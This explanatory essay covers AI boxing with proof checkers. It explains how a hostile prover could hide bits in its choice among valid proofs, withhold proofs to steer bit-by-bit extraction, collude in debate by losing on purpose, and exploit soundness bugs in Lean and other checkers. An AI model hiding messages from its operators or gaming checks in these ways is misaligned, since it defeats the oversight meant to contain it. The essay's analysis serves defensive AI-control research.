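Christiano would not let even a valid proof out of the box, because the prover could hide a message in its choice among the many valid ones. A prover that can find N valid proofs can send log<sub>2</sub> N bits by choosing among them. For example, if a proof relies on ten lemmas that do not depend on one another, the prover can present them in 3,628,800 different orders, so its choice of order can convey almost 22 bits. It can also choose the names of variables, or choose between two equivalent arguments. A hundred such two-way choices give 2<sup>100</sup> valid proofs and a hundred bits of message, about a dozen characters of text.

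Hiding a message in a proof is even easier in ZF. The prover can fill the blank in one of ZF's axiom patterns with a formula that encodes the message. This adds a legitimate axiom that has nothing to do with the theorem. A filter could delete the lines that the conclusion does not depend on, but the prover's other choices would remain.

Machines now produce proofs too long for anyone to find such a message by reading them. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alice wanted to ask about, has had a proof since November 2026. Levent Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge worked with the AI model Claude, and the exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes, or about half a trillion bits, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证*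 (2026). Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent checker accepted the whole file in under 28 minutes. A hostile prover that wrote a file of that size and could freely choose one bit in every million would have room for about 61,600 characters, or some twenty pages of text.

### Finding a proof one bit at a time

Christiano's remedy is to extract the proof without letting any prover send it. The operators ask a series of questions, each to a fresh prover, and each time only the checker's 1 or 0 leaves the box.

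1. Ask for a valid proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the box outputs 1. Call that length L.
2. Ask for a valid proof of length L that begins with 0. If the box outputs 1, write down 0 as the first bit. If it outputs 0, write down 1.
3. Ask for a valid proof of length L that begins with the bits written down so far, followed by 0. Choose the next bit in the same way, and repeat until there are L bits.

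The checker now tests whether the submitted string has the right length and beginning, as well as whether it is a valid proof. The operators use the answers to assemble the proof outside the box. If the provers submit a proof whenever they can, the result is the shortest valid proof they can find. If they can find several of that length, it is the first in dictionary order, with 0 before 1.

Suppose a theorem has exactly three valid proofs, 0110, 0111 and 1010. The box outputs 0 for lengths 1 to 3 and outputs 1 for length 4. The table shows the remaining four questions, first with honest replies and then with replies from a prover that withholds its proof when the operators ask about the prefix 0.

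| Question | Prefix, all honest | Output | Prefix, one proof withheld | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (withheld) |
| 6 | 00 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 7 | 010 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 0110 | 1 | 1010 | 1 |
| Proof obtained | 0110 | | 1010 | |

In the second run, every later prover is honest, and the operators still end up with a different proof. If only the proof for question 8 in the first run had been withheld, they would have obtained 0111. So the operators can end up with any of the three proofs, depending on which provers submit nothing, and all three pass the checker. The provers could also withhold every short proof until the operators allowed proofs long enough to contain a message. One commenter described the problem in terms of SAT, where a prover can prove a yes but not a no, so whenever the true answer is yes, the prover can choose which bit to return.

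The operators can catch some failures. If the box outputs 0 for a prefix followed by 0, they can ask about the same prefix followed by 1. If that answer is also 0, the two answers contradict the earlier 1 for the shorter prefix, and the operators know that a prover missed a proof or withheld it. This test would not detect the withheld proof in the table, because a valid proof beginning with 1 exists. The operators would find out only if someone later discovered 0110 or 0111, and even then they could not tell whether the prover had been unwilling or unable to provide it.

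Another reader asked why the operators shouldn't just ask a prover for its shortest proof. Christiano answered that they could not check a claim that a proof was the shortest, or punish a false one. With his smaller questions, a prover can be dishonest only by withholding a proof. At the time, he thought rewards and punishments could prevent that.

### From two trillion questions to about eighty

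The prefix search needs about two questions per bit, one to find the length and one to find the bit. A proof of a trillion bits would take two trillion questions, or about 38 million years at the ten-minute interval Christiano suggested for his filter. He therefore sketched a faster method, which would take about 80 questions, or a little over thirteen hours.

Part of the saving comes from finding the length by binary search. The operators first ask for a proof of at most half a trillion bits. Depending on the reply, they then ask for one of at most a quarter or three quarters of a trillion, and so on. Each question halves the range, and since 2<sup>40</sup> is slightly more than a trillion, forty questions are enough.

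The other forty narrow down the proofs of that length. A commenter objected that so few one-bit answers could not spell out the first proof in dictionary order. Christiano agreed, and said the method returns a random valid proof instead. The operators add random constraints until only one valid proof satisfies them all. They then let the last prover send a whole message, because only that proof can pass.

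To build a suitable constraint, the operators flip a coin for each position in the proof to decide whether to include it, then flip once more to decide whether the number of 1s in the included positions must be even or odd. Any given string has a one-in-two chance of passing, and whether it passes gives no information about whether any other particular string does. Suppose the coins select the first and fourth positions and require an even number of 1s. Of the three proofs above, 0110 has no 1s in those positions and passes, while 0111 and 1010 have one each and fail. If the last flip had come out "odd", all three results would have been reversed.

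If N proofs are valid, about N/2<sup>k</sup> of them remain after k constraints. For N = 1,000, the expected number is 500 after the first constraint and about 1 after the tenth.

The operators do not know N, but they can find the right k by binary search. They draw a long list of constraints in advance and ask for a valid proof that satisfies the first k. Adding a constraint can only remove proofs, so as k rises, honest replies change from 1 to 0 once and stay there. There are at most 2<sup>n</sup> proofs of n bits, so the right k is very unlikely to be much above n. For a trillion bits, this search takes about forty questions. Adding the forty used to find the length gives Christiano's estimate of 80. If each symbol of the proof takes eight bits, the second search needs three more questions.

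Even when the expected number of surviving proofs is one, the actual number may differ. If the constraints acted independently on each of the 1,000 proofs, ten constraints would leave exactly one proof about 37% of the time, none about 38% of the time, and two or more the remaining quarter of the time. Stopping at the last k with a survivor raises the chance of exactly one to about 72%. Before the last step, the operators can ask a prover for two different proofs that satisfy all the constraints. If the prover supplies two, the operators draw new constraints and start again.

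Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani introduced this use of random constraints in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986). They wanted to know whether SAT is hard only because the number of solutions varies so widely. They showed that, for programs that can use random choices, it remains just as hard when a formula has at most one solution. Their procedure has no oracle to tell it how many constraints to add, so it guesses. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 18*, proves that it leaves exactly one solution with probability at least 1/(8n) for a formula with n variables, which is one in eight trillion for a trillion variables. *Algorithmic Aspects of Todas Theorem* (2025) cites a proof that no procedure of this kind can beat a probability of order 1/n if it fixes its random choices before seeing the formula.

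The box avoids this limit because its answers guide the choice of k. *BQP, meet NP* (2024) explains that the chance of isolating a single solution no longer shrinks as n grows once we know roughly how many solutions there are.

The faster search is riskier if the provers are hostile, because the last one sends a full message rather than a single bit. Suppose there are 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> valid proofs of the right length. Honest replies would lead the operators to about a billion constraints, and on the way they would ask about k = 2<sup>29</sup> (roughly 537 million). If the prover withheld its proof at that one question, the search would end just below 537 million constraints, with about 2<sup>463,000,000</sup> proofs still able to pass. The last prover could choose any of them, and could encode a message of up to 58 megabytes in its choice. A request for two different proofs would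 expose this, unless the prover that received the request also withheld its answer.

In the prefix search, by contrast, provers would have to withhold about one proof for every two bits of a message they wanted to spell out. Two well-placed 0s can do far more damage in the fast method, so its safety depends even more on whether the provers provide proofs when they can.

### Correct answers that do harm

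If every prover submits a proof whenever it can find one, no prover can choose among the answers. The set of valid proofs determines the result of the prefix search, and when random constraints are used, the coin flips determine which proof survives. Christiano concluded that the genie had "exactly zero influence over which solution he gave you", in a sense he called strong but difficult to formalise.

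One difficulty is that both methods depend on which proofs the provers can find. A prover that thinks differently might find different proofs, so its abilities affect the result even if its aims do not. A reader suggested releasing a proof only if it came with a second proof that no shorter one existed. Christiano replied that he would expect a hundred smart people to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but very much doubted that they could prove they had found the shortest proof.

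Neither method changes what counts as a correct answer. In Christiano's example, almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. An operator who asked for a molecule meeting some checkable definition of a cure would then probably get a lethal one, even though no prover had picked it for being lethal. This risk is small for a proof of a theorem chosen in advance, since only a tiny share of the valid proofs would contain a readable threat by chance.

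It is larger for programs and designs, which people intend to use. The shortest program that passes a set of tests may do so by exploiting a gap in them, and a randomly chosen passing program may do something harmful that the tests don't cover. The operators can add requirements to rule out the harms they foresee, but a program must be able to check each requirement.

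## How a simple checker can confirm a "no": interactive proofs

A prover that finds a proof of φ can submit it. If φ has no proof of at most n symbols, the prover could show this by listing every failed candidate, but the list would be far too long to check.

The question "Does φ have no proof of at most n symbols?" belongs to *coNP*, the class of questions formed by swapping "yes" and "no" in the questions of NP. So does the question of whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable. According to the textbook chapter *Interactive Proofs*, theorists do not believe that unsatisfiable formulas always have short certificates. The certificates that SAT solvers produce for these formulas can reach hundreds of terabytes in extreme cases, according to *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024).

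In an *interactive proof*, the prover answers questions instead of handing over a document. The checker becomes a *verifier*, a fast program that can ask questions and toss coins. The prover may have unlimited computing power, and the verifier does not trust it. They exchange messages for a limited number of rounds, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

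- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol always gets the verifier to accept.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with only a tiny probability, whatever the prover does. Czerner and colleagues set the limit at 2<sup>−n</sup> for a claim of n bits.

### Why the questions have to be random

A verifier that tosses no coins can confirm nothing beyond NP. The prover can work out every question in advance, write down the whole conversation and submit it as a single document. This document is an ordinary certificate, because a fast program can check that the verifier would ask those questions and accept at the end.

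The verifier must also tolerate some risk of error. Rachlin and Savage, in *Complexity Classes VII*, point out that IP, the class of questions with interactive proofs, shrinks to NP if the verifier must never accept a false claim. Any conversation that ended in acceptance would then prove the claim and again be a certificate.

A verifier that can flip coins and accept a tiny risk of error can do far more. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a program can answer with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the program runs. A program can look for a proof of at most n symbols within that limit by trying one string, erasing it and trying the next, so PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. It also contains perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns, an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving,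 Christiano and Amodei, 2018). A winning strategy needs a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent might make, so it would usually be far too long to write down. A sufficiently powerful prover could still convince a fast verifier that one exists.

### The sum-check protocol on a small formula

The main tool behind Shamir's theorem is the *sum-check protocol* of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. It can show that the formula "(x or y) and not x and not y" is unsatisfiable. Anyone can check this by trying all four assignments, but a formula with 100 variables has 2<sup>100</sup> assignments, for which the protocol would need only 100 rounds.

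The prover and verifier first turn the formula into a polynomial, using rules that Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, set out. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not A" becomes 1 − A, "A and B" becomes AB, and "A or B" becomes A + B − AB. The result is

P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y).

P equals 1 for an assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for one that does not, so the sum of P over the four assignments is the number of satisfying assignments. The prover claims that this sum is 0.

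The verifier will test this claim by giving x and y values other than 0 and 1. These values have no meaning in logic, but the polynomial can still be evaluated at them. All arithmetic is modulo 13, so only the remainder after division by 13 counts. For example, 15 becomes 2 and −20 becomes 6. Because 13 is prime, the numbers 0 to 12 form a *field*, a number system in which one can divide by anything except 0. Katz's *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* states that a nonzero polynomial of degree d over a field has at most d roots.

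An honest run goes like this:

1. The prover adds P(x, 0) and P(x, 1), leaving x open, and sends the result, x − x².
2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1. Both give 0, so the total is 0, as claimed.
3. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 12, say 5, and sends it as the value of x. The prover's polynomial gives 5 − 25 = −20, which is 6. The prover is now committed to the claim that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = 6.
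4. The prover sends P(5, y), which simplifies to 10y² + 10y + 6.
5. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1. They give 6 and 26, and 26 is 0, so the total is 6, as claimed.
6. The verifier draws a value for y, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives 126, which is 9. The verifier now works out P(5, 3) from the formula itself and gets (−7)(−4)(−2) = −56, which is also 9. It accepts.

Dropping "and not y" from the formula leaves "(x or y) and not x", which has one satisfying assignment, with x false and y true. Its polynomial is Q(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x), and the sum is 1. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is still 0.

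The correct first polynomial is 1 − x². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 rather than the claimed 0, so the verifier would reject it. The prover instead sends the false polynomial x − x², which passes because its values add up to 0. The verifier draws 5, where the false polynomial gives 6 and the correct one gives 2 (modulo 13), so the prover has to defend a second false claim, that Q(5, 0) + Q(5, 1) = 6. The verifier would reject the correct polynomial, 3y + 6, so the prover sends 7y + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 6. The verifier then draws 3, where the prover's polynomial gives 27, which is 1 modulo 13. But Q(5, 3) is 28, which is 2, so the verifier rejects the claim.

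The prover could have escaped detection by luck. The polynomials x − x² and 1 − x² agree at x = 1, so if the verifier had drawn 1, the next claim would have been true and the prover could have been honest from then on. The same would have happened in the second round if the verifier had drawn 0, because 7y + 6 and 3y + 6 agree at y = 0. A prover that lies in this way gets past the verifier about 15% of the time.

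The same reasoning gives the general bound. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. So in each round, a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most d/p, where p is the prime. Over n rounds, the prover's chance of getting a false claim accepted is at most nd/p.

Thirteen is much too small for real use. The prime p should be larger than the number of assignments, since otherwise a formula with exactly p satisfying assignments would seem to have none. With such a prime, if a formula has 100 variables and each appears in at most 20 of its parts, the chance of a successful lie is below 2,000/2<sup>100</sup>, which is less than one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

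The protocol depends on the prover not knowing the random numbers before it replies. If the dishonest prover had known that 5 was coming, it could have sent 7 − x in the first round. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 6, which add up to 13, or 0 modulo 13, and its value at 5 is 2, the same as the correct polynomial's. The prover could then have answered every later question truthfully and had its false claim accepted.

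To cover all of PSPACE, the protocol must also handle statements such as "for every x there is a y". "For every" becomes a product of two values, and "there is" follows the rule for "or". Each of these steps can double the degree of the polynomial, which would soon make it too long to send. The protocol keeps the degree low by replacing x², x³ and so on with x, which doesn't change the polynomial's value when x is 0 or 1. The prover must justify each replacement to the verifier.

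### Fischer's IP-Oracle

In a 2022 LessWrong post, Simon Fischer proposed replacing the proof checker in the box with such a verifier. He called the result an *IP-Oracle AI*. The AI acts as the prover and communicates only with the verifier, and only the verifier's verdict leaves the box.

To confirm that φ has no short proof, the operators translate "φ has a proof of at most n symbols" into a logical formula and ask the prover to show that the formula is unsatisfiable. If the verifier outputs 1, there is no such proof, apart from a tiny chance of error. This method works only for proofs up to a fixed length. No program can decide in general whether φ has a proof of any length, so that problem lies outside PSPACE and no interactive proof of this kind can settle it.

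Fischer mainly used a confirmed "no" to stop the AI from choosing among correct answers. The operators can demand the shortest certificate, or the first in dictionary order if there are several of that length. A program can find it with little memory by trying candidates in order, so the task is within PSPACE. The AI can then either give the one acceptable answer or fail. The LessWrong post *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* similarly calls for questions that have one right answer and on which the operators can tell if the AI is lying.

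Fischer added that the operators do not need all of PSPACE for this, because they only have to confirm coNP answers. In the bit-by-bit search for a proof, they ask whether any valid proof of a certain length begins with certain bits. Such a proof confirms a yes, and a no is the coNP claim that none exists.

This prevents the attack in the earlier example, where a prover steered the operators from 0110 to 1010 by withholding a proof that began with 0. With an IP-Oracle, the operators write down 1 as the first bit only if a prover shows that no valid proof of that length begins with 0. Because 0110 is a valid proof, the prover would almost certainly fail, and the search would stop. A hostile prover can still stop the search at any point, but it can no longer lead the operators to a different proof.

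The operators could also skip the search. The prover would submit a complete proof and then show interactively that no valid proof is shorter and that none of the same length comes earlier in alphabetical order. If the verifier accepted both the proof and this demonstration, the box could release the proof at once, because the prover could not have chosen a different one.

An ordinary proof checker can give the operators a reliable yes, but a 0 from it is ambiguous. An interactive proof can also give them a reliable no, though a failed protocol is as ambiguous as a 0.

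### How much the prover has to compute

Fischer did not know how much work the protocol would add to solving the problem. The sum-check protocol described above can add an enormous amount. To write down its first polynomial, the prover adds up P over every assignment to the other variables, which means 2<sup>299</sup> assignments for a formula with 300 variables. An AI that had found a quick argument for the answer would still have to calculate this sum or find a shortcut to it.

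An interactive proof makes it easy to check that a proof is the shortest, but someone still has to establish that it is. Christiano doubted that people could do this for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Couillard and colleagues think the prover's running time explains why interactive proofs had not been used in practice. Theorists had counted only the verifier's time, so their provers went through every possibility even when the problem was easy. Couillard and colleagues instead built a prover around binary decision diagrams, which are compressed flowcharts of a formula. The extra time it needs to prove an answer is proportional to the time it takes to solve the problem with these diagrams. In their experiments the probability of error was at most 10<sup>−10</sup>, and running the verification k times reduces it to 10<sup>−10k</sup>.

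Czerner and colleagues did the same for a method from the 1960s that eliminates a formula's variables one at a time. Their verifier is only about 100 lines of code, but the method is several orders of magnitude slower than modern solvers.

In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (November 2026), Czerner, Krauss and colleagues describe a protocol that is closer to how current solvers work. It starts from a *resolution refutation*, a chain of steps that each combine "x or A" and "not x or B" into "A or B", until they reach a contradiction. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver that had found the refutation. A prover that went through every assignment would have had to consider up to 2<sup>250</sup> of them. For the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional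 checker.

However, the protocol is a poor fit for a hostile AI. It requires two provers that cannot communicate, and the verifier cannot test whether they are separate. Its designers say such protocols are unsuitable where security is needed. In their experiments, they also left out one of the protocol's two tests and trusted that the prover's data had the right form.

With these methods, proving an answer takes about as much computation as finding it, but finding it may still be too hard. Some unsatisfiable formulas have only exponentially long resolution refutations. If a prover could always show unsatisfiability in polynomial time, there would be fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most theorists think impossible. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* describes protocols in which the prover runs in polynomial time, but they are for problems that a program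 can already solve in polynomial time, and searching for a proof is not known to be one of them.

Sometimes an AI can submit a short, ordinary proof in ZF that φ has no proof of at most n symbols, and then the operators do not need an interactive protocol. The protocol is most useful when the only known reason for a "no" is a long calculation.

### Questions that depend on human judgement

The operators also have to state the question exactly. In the example, the verifier could set x to 5 because it had a formula for P. Suppose part of a computation involves asking a person whether a passage in a contract is fair. There is no formula for the person's answer, and nobody can say how that person would judge a passage in which a bit had the value 5.

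Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a proof that no interactive proof system can handle every computation that consults a black box of this kind. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all. But they find protocols for computations that tolerate some wrong answers. For example, if the black box is a person and changing any 1% of their judgements would leave the result the same, a prover has to falsify more than 1% of them to change it, and a verifier that checks a random sample is likely to find a false one. The sample size depends mainly on the share of wrong answers the computation tolerates.

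Debate avoids the polynomials by adding a second prover. In the protocol of *AI safety via debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person. If both play perfectly, a fast judge can settle every question in PSPACE, even if the judge consults a black box. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little. One debater writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. For a circuit of about a billion gates, the judge reads 30 bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more to check it.

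Real debaters do not play perfectly. A dishonest one can divide an easy question into sub-questions so hard that its opponent cannot find the false answer, even if both know there is one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the opponent instead estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true. An honest opponent can then win on average with about as much computation as the dishonest debater uses. However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments if small changes in those probabilities would overturn the conclusion.

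*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee from the average question to every question of the same kind. In the paper's example, a debater, Alice, defends a claim by saying that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support it. If most do not, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, and her opponent, Bob, has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking a random one of the papers she counted as supporting. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake could reverse the result, so Bob can win by pointing out that her argument is too sensitive. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can find a flaw in such arguments with substantially fewer queries.

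Debate is harder to defend when the AIs may be hostile, because it relies on one debater trying to win by telling the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. If both debaters preferred the false answer, the one assigned to argue for the truth could lose on purpose to get it past the judge. In the sum-check protocol, by contrast, the verifier will almost certainly reject a false claim whatever the prover wants.

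## The proof checker and the statement it checks

In an interactive proof, the verifier uses coin tosses that the prover cannot predict as protection against being deceived. An ordinary proof checker lacks this protection and must handle every input correctly while a hostile prover searches for one that it gets wrong. Sarma and Hay warned that a larger AI system might exploit defects in a mathematical tool to manipulate the person using it.

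The checker goes through a submitted proof line by line, as in the toy proof that 2 is even. It checks that each line is a well-formed statement of the formal system and is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. It then checks that the last line matches the theorem the operators wrote in advance. If any check fails, it outputs 0.

An error in any of these steps could make the checker accept a proof it should reject. If the checker let a line cite a later one, the prover could derive A from B and B from A, and so prove anything. If it let the prover add axioms, the prover could add the statement it was asked to prove. Without the final comparison, a correct proof of 0 = 0 would earn a 1 for any question.

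### Why proof assistants have small kernels

People usually write long formal proofs with a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light or Isabelle. The user gives it a tactic, for instance "simplify both sides", and the program expands this into elementary steps. The tactics, notation and search tools contain far too much code for anyone to vouch for, so the designers confine trust to a *kernel*, a small part of the program that every proof must pass. A bug in a tactic may stop the user from proving something true, but a sound kernel will still reject an invalid proof.

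The computer scientist Robin Milner pioneered the LCF approach, which Paulson (2017) describes as a way to let users' own code help construct proofs without compromising correctness. Programs that use this approach, such as HOL Light, have a special data type for theorems, and only the kernel's functions can create data of that type.

In Lean and Rocq, the tactics produce a complete proof for the kernel to check. This suits a box better, because the operators can export the proof and check it with a different program. Metamath is simpler still, as its checkers substitute strings of symbols into other strings and compare the results. Even the axioms come from the input file, so the operators would have to supply those themselves.

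HOL Light's kernel has roughly 400 lines of code, and programmers have written Metamath checkers of about the same length. Lean's kernel has several thousand lines and Rocq's has 20,000 or more. The extra code makes proofs shorter and faster to check, but it also makes errors more likely. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes how this happened in Lean. When the developers rewrote the system as Lean 4, they kept the old kernel but extended it, partly for speed, and introduced some *soundness bugs*, which are errors that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement.

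### The dispute about Gödel's theorem

In 2010, a commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* told Christiano that nobody could build a secure filter for proofs, even in principle. The commenter reasoned that Gödel had shown that every sufficiently complex formal system has statements it cannot evaluate, and that large programs are formal systems too. A checker given such a statement might ignore it, hang, crash or run malicious code from the AI. Patching the checker to ignore that statement would only create a new system with a bad statement of its own.

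Christiano and several others replied that this confuses finding proofs with checking them. Gödel's theorem implies that any program that takes a statement and searches for a proof or disproof will fail on some inputs. A checker is instead given a finished proof. Suppose the prover submits a supposed thousand-line proof of Gödel's statement G, which ZF cannot prove if ZF is consistent. The checker reads down to the first line that is neither an axiom nor the result of a rule and outputs 0, without having to work out whether G is true. There must be such a line, because otherwise ZF would prove G.

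One reply described checking a proof as about as complicated as parsing a simple grammar. Another pointed out that Gödel's argument depends on a program that checks proofs correctly.

The replies are right, and proof assistants have checked proofs of even Gödel's incompleteness theorems. According to the University of Cambridge's *Formalising Mathematics Using Isabelle*, researchers had mechanised the first theorem by 1986, and Lawrence Paulson later mechanised the second.

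Undecidability does affect Lean in one way. Its kernel often has to determine whether two expressions are equal by calculation, and under Lean's full rules no program can do this in every case, so a checker may give up on a valid step. When Sutherland ran the checker lean4lean on the 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof, five of them hit its default step limit and passed once the limit was raised. If a checker gives up on a valid proof, the operators get a false 0, which is much less dangerous than a false 1.

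The commenter also argued that one can only prove a program safe against particular attacks, because there are too many possible inputs to explore. Christiano answered that by the same logic nobody could rule out whole-number solutions of x<sup>5</sup> + y<sup>5</sup> = z<sup>5</sup>. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. The commenter then asked why large companies spend billions of dollars a year on testing if they could prove their software correct. A reader replied that the companies' programs are between a hundred and a hundred thousand times more complicated than a proof checker.

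The remaining objection is that people make mistakes when they write software. One participant first guessed that good programmers make about one error per million lines, and put the chance of an error-free checker at about 99.9%. After another reader supplied some evidence, the estimate rose to one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 400-line kernel has about a 4% chance of containing an error, a 7,000-line kernel has an even chance, and a 20,000-line kernel has an 86% chance. This calculation is crude, because it treats errors as random and independent and counts many that would never let a false proof through. However, a hostile prover would need only one error that let a false proof through.

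The same participant suggested keeping the prover ignorant of how the checker works, but did not know how to do that with an AI that also needs information about the world.

### Soundness bugs in real checkers

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, which has grown by roughly one a year. Agda, another proof assistant, has a bug tracker label for proofs of "false", from which any statement follows. The LessWrong post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026) counted 74 closed issues and 9 open ones under that label in January. HOL Light has a better reputation. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein observed that it had survived particularly intense audits and people were happily letting language models write proofs for it. Bernstein (2026) gives a translation of textbook proofs as an example. A simple design does not make a checker reliable without such scrutiny. One programmer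 reported finding soundness bugs in a couple of the major Metamath checkers, which few people had read closely.

Several holes in Lean's kernel became known within about six months of a reader's comment on *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* that it had no known holes. The Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July describe a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs already prevented that.

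A more serious case followed within days. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it proved nothing about the conjecture. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the file exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, because of an unrelated bug there. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

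The developers proposed a fix within an hour of the kernel bug being reported. They concluded that independent checking still works, since the false proof had needed two different bugs, but that users need the current version of each checker. Two checkers also give less protection if one copies the other. Lean4lean had the same kernel bug because it reused that part of the official design.

The Lean notes of 28 July add that the bug could get past *comparator*, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Notes for a later Lean release list more soundness fixes, including fixes for bugs that could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

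In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed that a false proof can also pass without any fault in the kernel. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The researchers had found a text operation that gave one result under Lean's logical definition and another in compiled code. They used the mismatch to prove a contradiction, then derived the theorem from it.

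Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the trick added one to this list that amounted to trusting the compiler. The bug affected the version of Lean that Alpöge used for the Riemann proof, but Sutherland audited that proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not rely on compiled code in this way.

People were deliberately looking for faults in these cases. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and he calls the apparent examples publicity stunts. That is reassuring about current use, where the AI's owners want a real proof and the AI mostly tries to supply one. It is weaker evidence about a boxed AI whose proofs are checked, because the operators there assume the prover is hostile. The bugs that AI models helped people find in 2026 show that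 such a prover could find bugs to exploit.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging more checkers. Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of them. If the operators of a box release a 1 only when several checkers accept a proof, a hostile prover has to write one file that all of them wrongly accept. But if even one checker wrongly rejects a valid proof, the operators release a 0.

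Breitner thought that the real solution was to prove that a checker accepts no false proofs. Some systems other than Lean already have such proofs. Candle, a version of HOL Light, comes with one that covers its machine code, and the MetaRocq project has verified a checker for much of Rocq's logic. Carneiro's lean4lean is a long-running attempt to do the same for Lean.

In July 2026, Breitner began with what he called a *verifying* checker, which had to justify each step it took with a proof in a simpler system based on set theory. A bug would matter less because the simpler system would expose a bad step. He built the checker with Claude and got it to handle a large part of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, but the extra proofs made it too slow. His later program, con-leche, is a *verified* checker. A proof about the whole program shows in advance that it cannot accept a false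 proof, so it does not have to justify each step as it runs.

The proof checker con-leche was ready just in time for the Riemann proof. Sutherland recorded that it accepted the full export in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. An older version had declined the file because it did not support one kind of definition used there. That failure was safe, and a checked box would have output 0.

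The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran their checks on an export that lists the proof steps without any of the executable code that Lean files may contain. This matters more for containment than the number of checkers does, because Lean normally runs code from a file while it builds the proof. Operators who opened a hostile prover's source files in the ordinary way would let the prover run code on their computer.

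Someone still has to trust the processor and operating system that a verified checker runs on, and check the proof that the checker is correct. Errors at those levels seem harder for a prover to exploit through a plain list of steps than a mistake in the kernel's logic, but nobody has convincingly quantified how much harder.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A perfect checker offers no protection against a mistake in the theorem. Suppose the operators want to ask about the twin prime conjecture and mean to submit this statement:

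*For every number N there is a prime p such that p > N and p + 2 is prime.*

By mistake, they type an "if":

*For every number N there is a prime p such that, if p > N, then p + 2 is prime.*

The second statement has a short proof using p = 3. If N is less than 3, then p + 2 is 5, which is prime. If N is 3 or more, then "3 > N" is false, and an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. So p = 3 works for every N. The checker correctly outputs 1, and the operators conclude that they have settled the problem, although they have learned nothing about it.

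A mathematician who read the proof would notice the mistake in the statement at once, but the operators of a checked box destroy the proof unread. They could limit the proof to a few hundred symbols, since a 1 for a famous open problem at that length would suggest a mistake in the statement. But a hostile prover could withhold a short proof under that limit and submit it when they allowed longer ones. The operators would do better to run an ordinary search program on the statement and its negation before giving either to the AI.

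Real formal statements contain traps of this kind. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, and the operators could easily leave out a clause. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the clauses one at a time and reports what changes. One clause excludes the negative even numbers, where zeta is zero for well-understood reasons. Without that clause, −2 is a counterexample, and Lean can prove the formal statement false. If Alice had left it out, the box could have correctly output 1 for the negation and convinced her that the Riemann hypothesis was false.

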